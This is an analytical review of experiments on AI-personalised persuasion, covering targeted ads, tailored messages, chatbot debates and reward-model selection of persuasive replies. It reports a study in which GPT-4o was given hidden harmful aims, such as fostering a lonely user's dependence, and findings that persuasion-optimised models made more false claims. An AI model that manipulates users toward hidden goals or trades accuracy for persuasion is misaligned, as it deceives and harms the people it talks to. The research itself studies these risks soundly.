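Choosing ads by a single characteristic of the viewer, such as party, made them up to 70% more persuasive than the best single ad. Adding characteristics such as age, ideology and moral values brought no extra benefit. The gain differed a lot between the two policies and was smaller in another experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign.

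A 70% gain is large compared with the 30% from perfect matching in the table. If two ads each moved people by 5 points on average, and two groups were equally easy to persuade, a 70% gain from matching would require each ad to move one group by 8.5 points and the other by 1.5. That fits Coppock's claim that people move in the same direction, but not his claim that they move by similar amounts. The disagreement matters less in practice because political ads usually have such small effects. A 70% gain would raise a 1-point effect to 1.7 points.

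One likely reason the extra characteristics did not help is that they overlap. Once a model has someone's party, adding her ideology and moral values will seldom change which ad it picks. Another is that finer groups leave less data for each estimate. Suppose 10,000 people each watch one of 20 ads, so that each ad has 500 viewers. Splitting them by party leaves about 250 viewers per ad in each group, while splitting them by four yes-or-no characteristics leaves about 31. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of a group's average is 1.6 points with 250 people and 4.5 with 31. The ads' true effects may differ by only a point or two, so the ad that scores best in a small group will often do so by chance. Statistical models can reduce this problem by pooling information across groups, but they cannot eliminate it.

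A longer profile would not solve that problem, because the missing data is about how people react. David Rand, one of the researchers, said in MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* (2023) that a company selling products through Facebook ads can learn who bought them and keep improving its targeting, while a political campaign rarely finds out whose opinion or vote an ad changed. An assistant that records which prompts its user responds to, as Meta designed Muse to do, collects some of the data that campaigns lack.

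Tailoring messages to people's preferences may add little persuasive power, even when those preferences differ widely. LSE Impact Blog's *Nano-targeting or mass appeal* (2025) reports that very finely targeted messages about climate policy were not unusually powerful, even though groups in society want different climate policies, which should make the subject well suited to tailoring.

However, *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) warns that average effects can hide effects on particular groups. It cites a large field experiment in which social media campaigns had no average effect on turnout but affected subgroups differently. Such differences would help a campaign decide whom to contact, but they would justify writing different messages only if another message worked better on the groups that did not respond.

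### Which traits should matter?

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, who study personalised persuasion, argued in a 2024 letter that researchers have often tailored messages to the wrong traits. The letter was about the experiment in which Hackenburg and Margetts found no gain from tailoring. In that experiment, GPT-4 received seven demographic facts and three political facts about each reader. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) summarises the reasoning that tailoring to a trait should not make a message more persuasive if people do not consider that trait important. For example, a 58-year-old man may not think about his age or sex when he considers a wealth tax. Teeny and Matz expect better results from tailoring to richer psychological traits, such as personality and moral values.

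The formula for imperfect matching supports part of their case. Suppose the two groups in the table are people who worry easily and people who do not, and a sender guesses each person's group from age and gender. If 55% of the guesses are right, the average effect is 5.15 points, a gain of 0.15 out of a possible 1.5. An experiment of ordinary size would not detect that gain, so a null result from tailoring to demographics cannot show that tailoring to personality would also fail.

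Teeny gives a marketing example in Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026). An advertiser might show a fantasy film to a science-fiction fan because the genres seem close, but some science-fiction fans can't stand dragons and elves. Knowing a particular viewer's dislikes would prevent this mistake. However, the example is about predicting what someone will enjoy, which is a different task from changing their mind about fantasy films.

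Hackenburg and Margetts replied that party, race, age and gender have a well-documented influence on political attitudes, voting and how people receive messages, so they found it puzzling to call the null result expected. They added that real campaigns have access to these facts but not to psychological traits. This second point seems stronger to them as an argument about real campaigns than about what is possible. A propagandist who has to infer personality from posts would also make many wrong matches, even if Teeny and Matz are right about which traits matter.

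They also agreed with Teeny and Matz that GPT-4 had not personalised the messages very much. The evidence that the messages differed by reader was statistically significant but marginal. The null result may therefore reflect how little the messages were tailored, as well as the weakness of the traits they were tailored to.

Critics can use Teeny and Matz's argument to explain away any failure of a matched message by saying afterwards that the trait did not matter to the reader. Researchers could avoid this by asking people beforehand how much the trait matters to their decision. If the argument is right, matching should work mainly on those who say the trait matters a lot.

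The argument fits the results of the trial by Yazan and colleagues. They had GPT-5.4 explain arguments about a flood-barrier budget in terms of each person's job, studies or hobbies. This made a neutral-sounding assistant less persuasive. A gardening analogy might hold a gardener's attention, but her hobby gives her no reason to favour one budget over another.

### Matching messages to motives and values

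Psychologists were matching messages to people's motives and values well before language models could write such messages. *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* describes two experiments from the 2016 US election. People read a short message against Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton that appealed either to loyalty, which conservatives endorse more than liberals do, or to fairness, which liberals endorse more. Conservatives supported Trump less after the loyalty message than after the fairness message, and liberals supported Clinton less after the fairness message than after the loyalty message.

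These results suggest that matching a message to its reader can matter, since the same criticism worked better in terms that suited the reader. The researchers made no prediction about liberals who read the messages against Trump, because these readers probably agreed already and a message that suited their values might have nothing left to change. Even the message that best matches a person's values can therefore fail to change their view if they already agree with it.

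Comparing matched with mismatched messages also exaggerates what a campaign would gain from personalisation. In the table, matched messages average 6.5 points and mismatched ones 3.5, a difference of 3. A campaign that didn't personalise would instead send everyone the best single message, and matching gains only 1.5 points over that. With the improved version of message A, the difference is still 3 points, but the gain falls to 0.5. Experiments that compare only matched with mismatched messages can therefore show a large advantage even when personalisation gains little or nothing.

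Here too, liking is easy to mistake for persuasion. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found that more liberal people were willing to donate more to politicians whose AI-written messages appealed to liberal values. These people may simply have favoured politicians who shared their values.

### Can a model foresee a change of mind?

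A more direct approach is to ask a model how far a given person's belief will move. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) tested this on 1,035 people in the US and UK who had asked GPT-4o for everyday advice on subjects such as money, health and relationships. In four of the six conditions, GPT-4o had a hidden aim, either harmful or beneficial. For example, someone who said she felt lonely might get an assistant instructed to make her depend on it. Some assistants also used a profile of the person. Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100, such as "AI can provide emotional or mental health support". With a harmful aim, the odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high.

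The researchers then had four models predict each person's second rating from the conversation, the statement and the first rating. In another version, the models also received the person's demographics, personality scores, moral values and life goals.

| Prediction by | Correlation with actual change | Correlation with profile added | Average miss, without profile | Average error, without profile |
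|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.45 | 14.3 points | −1.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.43 | 16.6 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 0.41 | 15.9 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 15.6 | −0.1 |

The correlations show that the models could partly predict how people's ratings would change, but their average errors were less impressive. Ratings moved up or down by an average of 15.7 points, so a forecaster who predicted no change for anybody would have been off by 15.7 points on average. Only GPT-4o clearly did better than that, and Llama and Gemini did worse. Some of the correlation may come from the first rating, because a person who starts at 95 has much more room to fall than to rise.

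The profiles noticeably helped only DeepSeek, even though they contained the kind of psychological traits that Teeny and Matz recommend. But in the personalised conditions, GPT-4o had already used the profile during the conversation, so the transcript may have contained much of the same information.

The models also erred in different directions. GPT-4o predicted too little movement on average, while Gemini and Llama predicted too much. DeepSeek showed almost no bias without profiles but predicted too little movement with them. Adding profiles lowered the average prediction of all four models. These averages count movement towards agreement as positive and movement away from it as negative, so they are only a rough guide to whether a model overestimates or underestimates how easily people change their minds.

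Signs of manipulation in the text were even less informative. Shen and colleagues applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion, and most of the scores had almost no relation to how far beliefs moved. The strongest correlation was 0.14, for a rating of overall persuasiveness from 1 to 5.

All four models are older than the leading ones of December 2026, which may predict better. But their task was easier than a persuader's in one respect, because they read the whole conversation, including the person's own replies, in which she might have said that she was convinced. To choose a message, a model would have to predict her reaction to at least two different messages before she had replied. A model could also get a good correlation just by identifying people who are easily persuaded, which would help it choose whom to talk to but not what to tell them.

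## Experiments with tailored written messages

A model might write persuasive messages even if it cannot predict who will change their mind. To test this, researchers have a model write a message for a particular reader and compare that reader's reaction with the reactions of people who got something else. The simplest experiments use a single message, with no conversation. Three teams published such experiments between January and June 2024. Simchon et al. and Matz et al. reported that tailoring made messages more persuasive, while Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit.

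### The disagreement of 2024

*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* dealt with one personality trait, openness to experience, which is a liking for new ideas and experiences. The researchers chose 10 real political ads from a collection of 1,552 that Facebook had shown to UK users, and used a language model to score how much each ad's text should appeal to open people. Then 440 people rated how persuasive the ads were, from 1 to 5, and filled in a personality questionnaire. For person $i$ and ad $j$, the mismatch was

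$$\text{mismatch}_{ij} = \big|\,z(\text{openness}_i) - z(\text{openness}_j)\,\big|$$

where $z$ turns each score into a number of standard deviations above or below the average. Ratings fell by about 0.07 points for each unit of mismatch, and by 0.08 in a repeat with about 800 people.

The researchers then had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite ads in two versions, one for people high in openness and one for people low in it. About 800 people rated each model's ads. Ratings fell by 0.01 points per unit of mismatch for GPT-3, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and by 0.03 for ChatGPT, which was significant. The models' tailoring therefore had less than half the effect of the differences between real ads. Part of the real ads' effect may have come from matching people's politics rather than their personality, because the ads argued for different things and open people are more likely to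 be left-wing, whereas the two versions of each rewritten ad had the same politics.

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* followed in February, with seven experiments on 1,788 people. Matz and her colleagues used GPT-3 and ChatGPT 3.5, with prompts as short as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". In the first experiment, 120 people saw that ad next to one written for someone "reserved and quiet" and rated on a scale which was more effective. A person one standard deviation more extraverted than average leaned towards the extraverted ad by 0.40 standard deviations. Openness and conscientiousness had similar effects, but agreeableness had none.

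A repeat with 471 people gave smaller effects, from 0.16 to 0.29 for the same three traits. Telling some of these participants beforehand that an AI had tailored the ads to different personalities made no significant difference. Similarly, Carrella and colleagues later reported that warning popups did not eliminate the advantage of targeted political ads.

Matching worked less consistently on other subjects. People preferred climate action speeches that appealed to their own moral values for three of the five values tested. Matching had no significant effect for exercise messages, which stressed either achieving good outcomes or preventing bad ones. In another experiment, each of 320 people saw only one iPhone ad and one climate speech. They rated matched messages as more effective, but these messages did not make them significantly more willing to pay for the phone or donate to the politician.

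Only the last of the seven experiments included a generic message. The researchers invited back 297 people whose personalities they had measured six to nine months earlier. They picked the trait on which each person was most unusual, and ChatGPT wrote two ads to suit that trait, one for a weekend in Rome and one for Nike trainers. On the seven-point scale, people who first saw the personalised Rome ad rated it 0.43 points higher than others rated a generic one, and they were willing to spend $117 more on the trip. For the trainers, the gains were 0.17 points and $5, and neither was significant.

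The Rome result is the paper's best evidence that personalisation adds something, but the quality of the writing could also explain it. The generic Rome ad printed as an example has about 70 words, while the three personalised ones have between 90 and 120. PRISM-X showed that people tend to prefer longer chatbot replies. The experiment did not include an ad tailored to the wrong personality, which would have been a useful check because it would probably have been longer too.

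The researchers used one trait per person because ChatGPT handled a full profile badly. It wrote separate sentences for openness, extraversion and conscientiousness instead of a single message for somebody who combined all three.

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* appeared in June and covered far more people, 8,587 US adults. In July 2023, as participants took the survey, GPT-4 wrote each of them outside the control group an argument of about 200 words for one of four policy positions. For the tailored messages, GPT-4 received one, three, five, seven or nine facts about the reader and an instruction not to mention them. The control group read nothing. All participants then answered five questions about a policy. The table gives each kind of message's effect in percentage points.

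| Subject | Generic | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Average of all four | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, tailored messages did 1.37 points worse than generic ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The reported P-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −3.6 to +0.9, so a personalisation gain of more than a point is unlikely with this model and these prompts. On China and NATO, the tailored messages were significantly less persuasive than the generic ones. Most participants already supported renewable energy, which may be why no message on that subject had much effect.

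Each additional fact GPT-4 was given about a reader raised the message's effect by 0.13 points on average, which was not significantly different from zero. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may write for the most common opinion in a group, so that a Democrat who disagrees with most other Democrats gets a message that feels stereotyped. Tailored messages also made readers 3 percentage points more likely to suspect an AI author.

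### Better than a mismatch but worse than a generic message

The NATO results show how comparing only matched and mismatched messages can exaggerate the gain from personalisation. The generic message raised support by 8.37 points, messages written for the reader by 5.62, and messages written for somebody else by 0.96. The difference between the last two was highly significant, and researchers who had tested only those would have reported that correct personalisation made messages almost six times as persuasive. A campaign that personalised its messages would have gained 2.75 points less than one that used the generic message.

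These results are compatible because tailoring can narrow a message's appeal. A writer addressing a young renter may replace the argument about NATO that most people find convincing with one that seems to suit young renters. The young renter still gets a fairly relevant argument, but a retired homeowner who receives the same message gets neither the best general argument nor one meant for him.

NATO is the most striking of the four subjects, though. Across all four, correctly tailored messages beat wrongly tailored ones by a non-significant 1.7 points.

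Simchon and colleagues compared only better-matched ads with worse-matched ones, and did not test whether people preferred the rewritten ads to the originals. Six of the seven experiments by Matz and colleagues have the same limitation, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot say whether matched messages gained or mismatched ones lost. Most of their results could therefore be right even if personalisation adds nothing to a good generic message. Only the Rome ad directly contradicts the null result from GPT-4.

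### A second test on political opinions

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* reports two experiments run in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on what schools should teach about controversial subjects with 1,819. The researchers asked each person three questions about the subject, had GPT-4 argue against the person's initial view, and then repeated the questions. In each experiment, about 310 people read a generic message, about as many read a customised one, and others had conversations with the model. For the customised message, GPT-4 received the person's age, gender, race, religion, income, occupation, education, home town, party and ideology, among other facts.

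Customised and generic messages changed opinions by similar amounts and had similar effects on people's willingness to vote for a candidate who shared the message's position. This held for people who started out liberal, conservative or neutral.

Argyle and colleagues calculated that they could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 to 2 percentage points. Their messages moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 points. The largest gain Tappin and colleagues found from matching existing ads to viewers was 70%, which here would have been 1.8 to 2.8 points. The experiment would probably have detected a gain that large, but it could easily have missed one of half a point, about what personalisation added in the UK conversation experiments.

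To check how the messages differed, they also converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then plotted the texts so that similar ones appeared close together. The customised and generic messages formed separate clusters. But when GPT-4o reduced each message to a one-sentence summary of its main argument, the clusters overlapped almost completely. GPT-4 had mostly given everyone the same argument, presented in different ways.

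The researchers wanted this so that any difference in persuasion would not come from better arguments, but it limits what the null result can show. GPT-4 had no information about why each person held their view, so it could not address their particular reasons. The experiment is therefore good evidence that adapting the presentation of an argument to someone's demographics and politics adds little, but weaker evidence about choosing a different argument for each person.

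### Donations and the cost of a wrong profile

These experiments all recorded what people said, whereas Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, recorded what people did with money. In two US experiments, with 658 and 642 people, each participant saw six short social media posts asking for donations to six cancer research charities. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the posts and people wrote the other three. Each set of three had a generic post, one tailored to the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and one tailored to the opposite profile. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman. Participants then divided a 10-cent bonus between themselves and the charities.

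In the first experiment, personalised posts did not raise significantly more than generic ones, but falsely personalised posts raised less. Among people who donated, personalised posts received a share of the money 3.8 percentage points larger than falsely personalised posts did. In the second experiment, personalised posts did better than generic ones, each receiving 13.7% of the bonus on average compared with 11.1%, while falsely personalised posts did about as well as generic ones, at 11.0%.

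The researchers think personalisation worked better in the second experiment because its human writers were ordinary Americans writing for people like themselves. In the first, academically trained writers often wrote for groups they did not belong to. This could explain a change in the human posts' results, but not in the results of GPT-4.5's posts, which were identical in both experiments. Personalisation also did not help the model's posts significantly more or less than the human ones. The second experiment is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4.5 in particular is good at tailoring.

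The gain was also tiny in absolute terms, about a quarter of a cent per post. Six charities were competing for the same 10 cents, so a personalised post may have taken money from other charities without making anyone more generous.

The harm from a wrong profile was clearer in people's opinions of the posts. In the second experiment, GPT-4.5's generic and personalised posts were rated almost equally persuasive, at 4.94 and 4.93 out of 7, but its falsely personalised posts scored 4.55. False personalisation did not lower the ratings of the human-written posts, perhaps because their writers had tailored them less heavily.

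Participants could also like or dislike each post. Counting a like as 1 and a dislike as −1, GPT-4.5's posts averaged 0.65 when generic, 0.68 when personalised and 0.46 when falsely personalised. If a sender's profiles are right with probability $p$, personalising beats the generic post only when

$$0.68p + 0.46(1-p) > 0.65$$

which requires $p$ to be above about 86%. GPT-4o did slightly worse than that when it guessed people's party from their Reddit comments. This threshold is only a rough guide. The gain from correct personalisation was not significant, so the true threshold could be much lower, or there might be no gain at all. The false profiles were also wrong about nearly everything, and a sender who misjudges only someone's religion would probably lose less.

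### Two tests of advertising

A tailored ad can easily get high ratings because its audience is receptive, rather than because the message is well matched to them. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 write one-line ads for an invented phone, aimed at people high in either openness or neuroticism. Each of 400 people rated one ad, written by either GPT-3.5 or a human. Highly open people rated the phone 4.14 out of 5 after seeing GPT-3.5's openness ad, and other people rated it 3.71. For the neuroticism ad, the intended audience gave slightly lower ratings than other people, but the difference was not significant.

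The openness result comes from comparing different people who read the same ad. Open people may simply be more interested in a new phone and so rate any ad for it more highly. The experiment had no generic ad to test for this.

In a second experiment, with 800 people, the researchers tested ads that weren't personalised. They used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 to write ads based on general principles of persuasion, such as expert endorsement or popularity, and added AI-generated pictures. When people compared these ads with human-made ones, 59.1% preferred the AI version. The second experiment also used better models and gave the ads their own pictures, so comparing it with the first can't show whether general appeals work better than personal ones. The two experiments do suggest that generic AI-written ads are becoming harder to beat, but the 59.1% result comes from only a few pairs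 of ads.

*How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written ads on Meta's platforms, where people did not know they were in an experiment. The ads promoted a Guardian travel article to four groups in the UK: women, men, people aged 18 to 24 and people over 55. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 wrote the candidate ads. The personalised ads used their target group's style of language, added themes likely to interest the group, or emphasised details of the article likely to appeal to it. Each version reached about 480 to 820 people. The table shows the share who engaged with the ad, for example by liking or sharing it.

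| Group | Picture only | Generic text | Group's style | Added themes | Chosen details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26% | 21% | 27% | 26% | 25% |
| Men | 21% | 22% | 20% | 24% | 21% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 24% | 20% | 26% | 22% | 21% |
| Over 55 | 13% | 19% | 14% | 20% | 19% |

Overall, none of the three methods significantly increased engagement. Ads written in what the model took to be older people's style significantly reduced engagement among over-55s. Women and young adults responded more to ads in their own group's style than to the generic ad, but hardly more than to the picture alone. For these two groups, the generic text seems to have made the ad slightly worse, and the personalised text only made up for that.

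This test was realistic but not a proper randomised experiment. Meta's system divides users between the ads, but then shows each ad to those who seem likely to respond. A difference in engagement could therefore come from the text or from the people Meta selected. Liking an ad for a travel article is also very different from changing an opinion.

El Fraihi and colleagues also showed the ads to 800 people in a survey. Men, women and young adults most often chose the generic ad as the most appealing, although it had no clear advantage on Meta's platforms. Older people said their peers would like the ad in older people's style best, but that version had reduced engagement in their group.

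The text also affected who saw the ads. In a separate test, the researchers let Meta choose the audience without instructions about age or gender. When the ad had only a picture, 63% of the people reached were men. An ad written in a style meant for women reduced this to 54%. But two of the three ads written for people over 55 reduced that group's share of the audience from 14% to about 8%. Tailoring can therefore make a message less likely to reach its intended audience.

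### Why the results disagree

Only the experiments with a generic message could estimate the personalisation gain, and their results are less contradictory than those of the whole group.

| Experiment | Information about the reader | Outcome | Gain over generic message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, Rome | One personality trait | Rating out of 7, price | +0.43 points, +$117 |
| Matz and colleagues, trainers | One personality trait | Rating out of 7, price | Not significant |
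| Hackenburg and Margetts | One to nine demographic and political facts | Opinion | Not significant |
| Argyle and colleagues | Demographics, party and ideology | Change of opinion | Not significant |
| Caffier and colleagues, first | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | Donation | Not significant |
| Caffier and colleagues, second | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | Donation | +2.6% of the bonus |
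| El Fraihi and colleagues | Age or gender | Engagement | Not significant overall |

Part of the remaining disagreement comes from how studies measure persuasion. Simchon and colleagues defend their use of persuasiveness ratings by citing a meta-analysis, a study that combines earlier results, in which ratings correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions. That means ratings account for only about 17% of the variation in those outcomes. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) warn that such ratings may overstate persuasion, and they used other measures where they could. Their analysis cannot settle the question about personalisation, because only one of its 12 results involved personalised messages, and that one came from live debates.

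In the second donation experiment, however, people gave more to the charities with personalised posts even though they did not rate GPT-4.5's personalised posts as more persuasive than its generic ones. Ratings can therefore understate the effect of personalisation as well as overstate it.

The generic messages also differed in strength. Matz and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write a short ad for a weekend in Rome. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 that it was an expert in political persuasion and asked it to choose the most persuasive arguments, tone and style. A personalised message has more room to improve on an ordinary ad than on a message already written to be as persuasive as possible.

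The effect of the information used is harder to separate from that of the subject. The one clear gain in ratings came from messages that used psychological data to promote a holiday, while the political experiments used mostly demographic data. Teeny and Matz would expect personality to work better than demographics, but a holiday may also be easier to personalise than a policy. One person might visit Rome for the nightlife and another for the museums, but someone's age or occupation often gives them no special reason to support sanctions on China. Even personality data did not significantly help to sell trainers, which offer fewer different attractions than a city.

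None of these experiments combined psychological data, a political subject, a strong generic message and a measure of opinion. That combination would test Teeny and Matz's argument where it matters most for propaganda. The newest model used to write personalised messages was GPT-4.5, from early 2025, and none of the models had data on how the same reader had responded to earlier messages.

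## Experiments with tailored conversations

A chatbot can tailor a conversation to a person by using facts it was given about them beforehand and what they say along the way. Nearly all experiments have varied only the facts given beforehand.

### GPT-4 against human debaters

The most quoted result comes from short online debates. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 900 people to 12 conditions, in which they debated either GPT-4 or another person. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, education, employment, ethnicity and political affiliation. The topics were grouped by whether people's opinions on them were weak, moderate or strong.

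GPT-4 with the personal data was more persuasive than humans in 64.4% of the pairs of debates where the two were not equally persuasive. This figure restates another result, that debating GPT-4 with the data raised the odds of a higher level of agreement afterwards by 81.2%. Gizmodo misreported it as GPT-4 being 64.4% more persuasive than its human rivals.

To see how the two figures connect, pick some level of agreement. Let $p$ be the share of people who reach it after debating GPT-4, and $q$ the share who reach it after debating a human. Now pair up one person from each group at random. Among the pairs in which only one of the two reaches that level, the share in which it is the person who debated GPT-4 is

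$$\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q)+q(1-p)} = \frac{\text{OR}}{1+\text{OR}}, \qquad \text{OR} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{q/(1-q)}$$

An 81.2% increase in the odds means an odds ratio of 1.812. If 30% of people reached a given level of agreement after debating a human, about 44% would reach it after debating GPT-4. In 100 random pairs of people, one from each group, GPT-4 would do better in about 31, the human in 17, and neither in the other 52. GPT-4 would therefore do better in 64.4% (1.812/2.812) of the pairs that weren't tied.

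This comparison also mixes two advantages, since the winner was GPT-4 and had personal data. Isolating the gain from personalisation requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the data. The original article reported that difference as significant (P = 0.04), but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) traces that value to a calculation error. With the right comparison group, the data raised the odds of higher agreement by 48.7% (95% confidence interval −2.9% to +127.6%, P = 0.07). In pairs without a tie, GPT-4 with data would beat GPT-4 without it about 60% of the time, though the results are compatible with anything from 49% to 69%.

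So the experiment did not establish that personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive, although a large gain is still possible. It also did not show that GPT-4 can beat ordinary people without such data. The two odds ratios imply that GPT-4 without data had only about 22% higher odds than human opponents. An earlier working paper on the experiment, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), reported results from 820 people and also found no significant lead over humans for GPT-4 without data (P = 0.31).

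*Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2024) had 33 people debate GPT-4o-mini. Their opinions moved by 0.48 points on a seven-point scale when the model had their demographics and personality scores, and by 0.78 points when it had neither. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.46 points, so the experiment is too small to show whether personalisation helped or hurt.

### What moved opinions in the largest experiments

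The three UK experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025 had enough participants to detect a small gain. They covered 19 models and 707 political issues. A conversation could last from two to ten turns, and on average people stayed for seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers tried three ways of personalising it:

- In the prompt, they gave the model the person's initial rating of the issue and the person's own explanation of it.
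- In fine-tuning, they trained models on earlier conversations together with the participants' ratings, explanations and nine demographic and political facts.
- In the reward model, they used the same information to choose between possible replies.

Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. Conversations without it moved people by 8.5 points, so it increased the effect by about 5%. No method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments.

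The reward model needs some explanation, because it is close to what a determined propagandist might build. The researchers took 56,283 conversations with GPT-4o and trained another copy of GPT-4o to predict how much a person's belief would change, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. If $h$ is the conversation so far and $y_1, \dots, y_{12}$ are the candidates, the reply is

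$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y_i}\; r(h, y_i)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. The personalised version used $r(h, u, y_i)$, where $u$ stands for the facts about the person.

| Change | Points gained |
|---|---|
| Personalising the conversation | 0.43 |
| Using a reward model with proprietary models | 0.63 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to supply facts and evidence | 2.29 |
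| Using a reward model with open models | 2.32 |
| Replacing GPT-4o of August 2024 with that of March 2025 | 3.50 |

The reward model raised the persuasive effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 to 9 points, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in the preprint. This made it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anybody can download such a model and run it without a company's safeguards. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations added only 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant.

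Hackenburg and colleagues wrote eight persuasion strategies into prompts. The most effective was to supply a lot of information, which moved people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a prompt with only the instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies that pay more attention to the person did worse than this basic prompt: moral reframing, which puts an argument in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks questions and listens. The researchers caution that these strategies may work better when humans use them than they did with the models tested.

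Strategies that produced more factual claims persuaded more, by about 0.30 points per extra claim, although the researchers did not vary the number of claims directly. Among the open models, the reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at that rate would account for only about 0.35 points of its 2.32-point effect. The rate comes from comparing prompts and may not apply to the reward model, but the reward model probably also chose better claims or better answers to what the person had just said.

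The researchers take the small gain from personalisation as support for Coppock's view that people respond to the same message in much the same way. The gain would be small if he were right, but also if people differed a lot and the models were bad at working out how. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by finding arguments that reliably work better on one group than another, then checking whether the model picks the right one for each group.

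### More persuasive and less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues also used a model with web search to check 466,769 of the models' claims, and its ratings agreed well with professional fact-checkers' ratings. It rated 81% of the claims accurate, but accuracy tended to fall where persuasion rose. When prompted to supply information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims, compared with 78% under other prompts. The same instruction lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The March 2025 GPT-4o was also 12.5 points less accurate than the older version, and the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 points.

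Falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims. To test this, the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information. It was slightly less persuasive than with the ordinary instruction to supply information, but the difference was not significant. The test was weak, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, though, those with more false claims were no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

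Finally, they estimated the effect of combining the most effective model, prompt, training and personalisation. The predicted shift was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. Among people who initially disagreed, the combination's predicted shift was 26.1 points. With this combination, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. In the average condition, they made fewer than six claims, and 16% were inaccurate. Somebody who wanted only to persuade could therefore spread a lot of false information unintentionally.

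### Removing personalisation from conversations with voters

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin and colleagues had voters in the US, Canada and Poland talk to chatbots that argued for a candidate. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* describes the resulting shifts in candidate preference as larger than those that video advertising usually achieves. Such shifts could still be small, since the campaign ads that Coppock and colleagues tested hardly persuaded anyone.

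Yazan and colleagues describe a study in which a chatbot tailored its answers to political preferences that each voter had provided. After three experiments, the researchers analysed which strategies were associated with larger shifts, and personalisation appeared to be the most effective. They then ran a fourth experiment that included a group without personalised answers, and found no significant difference between the groups.

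The later analysis could easily have been misleading. Every conversation in the first three experiments used the voter's preferences, so the analysis could only compare conversations that happened to contain more tailoring with ones that contained less. A voter who explains at length what matters to her gives the chatbot more to work with, but she may also be more open to changing her mind. The fourth experiment avoids this problem because it assigned personalised answers at random. Its null result does not support the idea that personalisation moved these voters, though it does not rule out a gain as small as the 0.43 points in the UK.

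### How AI beat the experts

Skilled human persuaders can read the person they are talking to, which might give them an advantage over a chatbot if profiles add so little. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which covers four experiments with 6,923 people. They released the results in June and added a follow-up in November. The human persuaders, who could prepare in advance and win bonuses of £1,000, included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters and professional canvassers. The AI persuaders, which were told to supply information, included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20.

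In the first three experiments, people discussed UK policies. AI moved them by an average of 13.9 points across the first two, 6.0 points more than the debaters did in the first. The debaters then got a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their results and see what it would have said at key moments, but they still trailed by 4.1 points. In the third experiment, the canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations, trailed by 5.9 points.

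The researchers next slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match the debaters.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before each message | Compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | −6.0 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | −4.1 points |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 seconds | −4.2 points |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | – |

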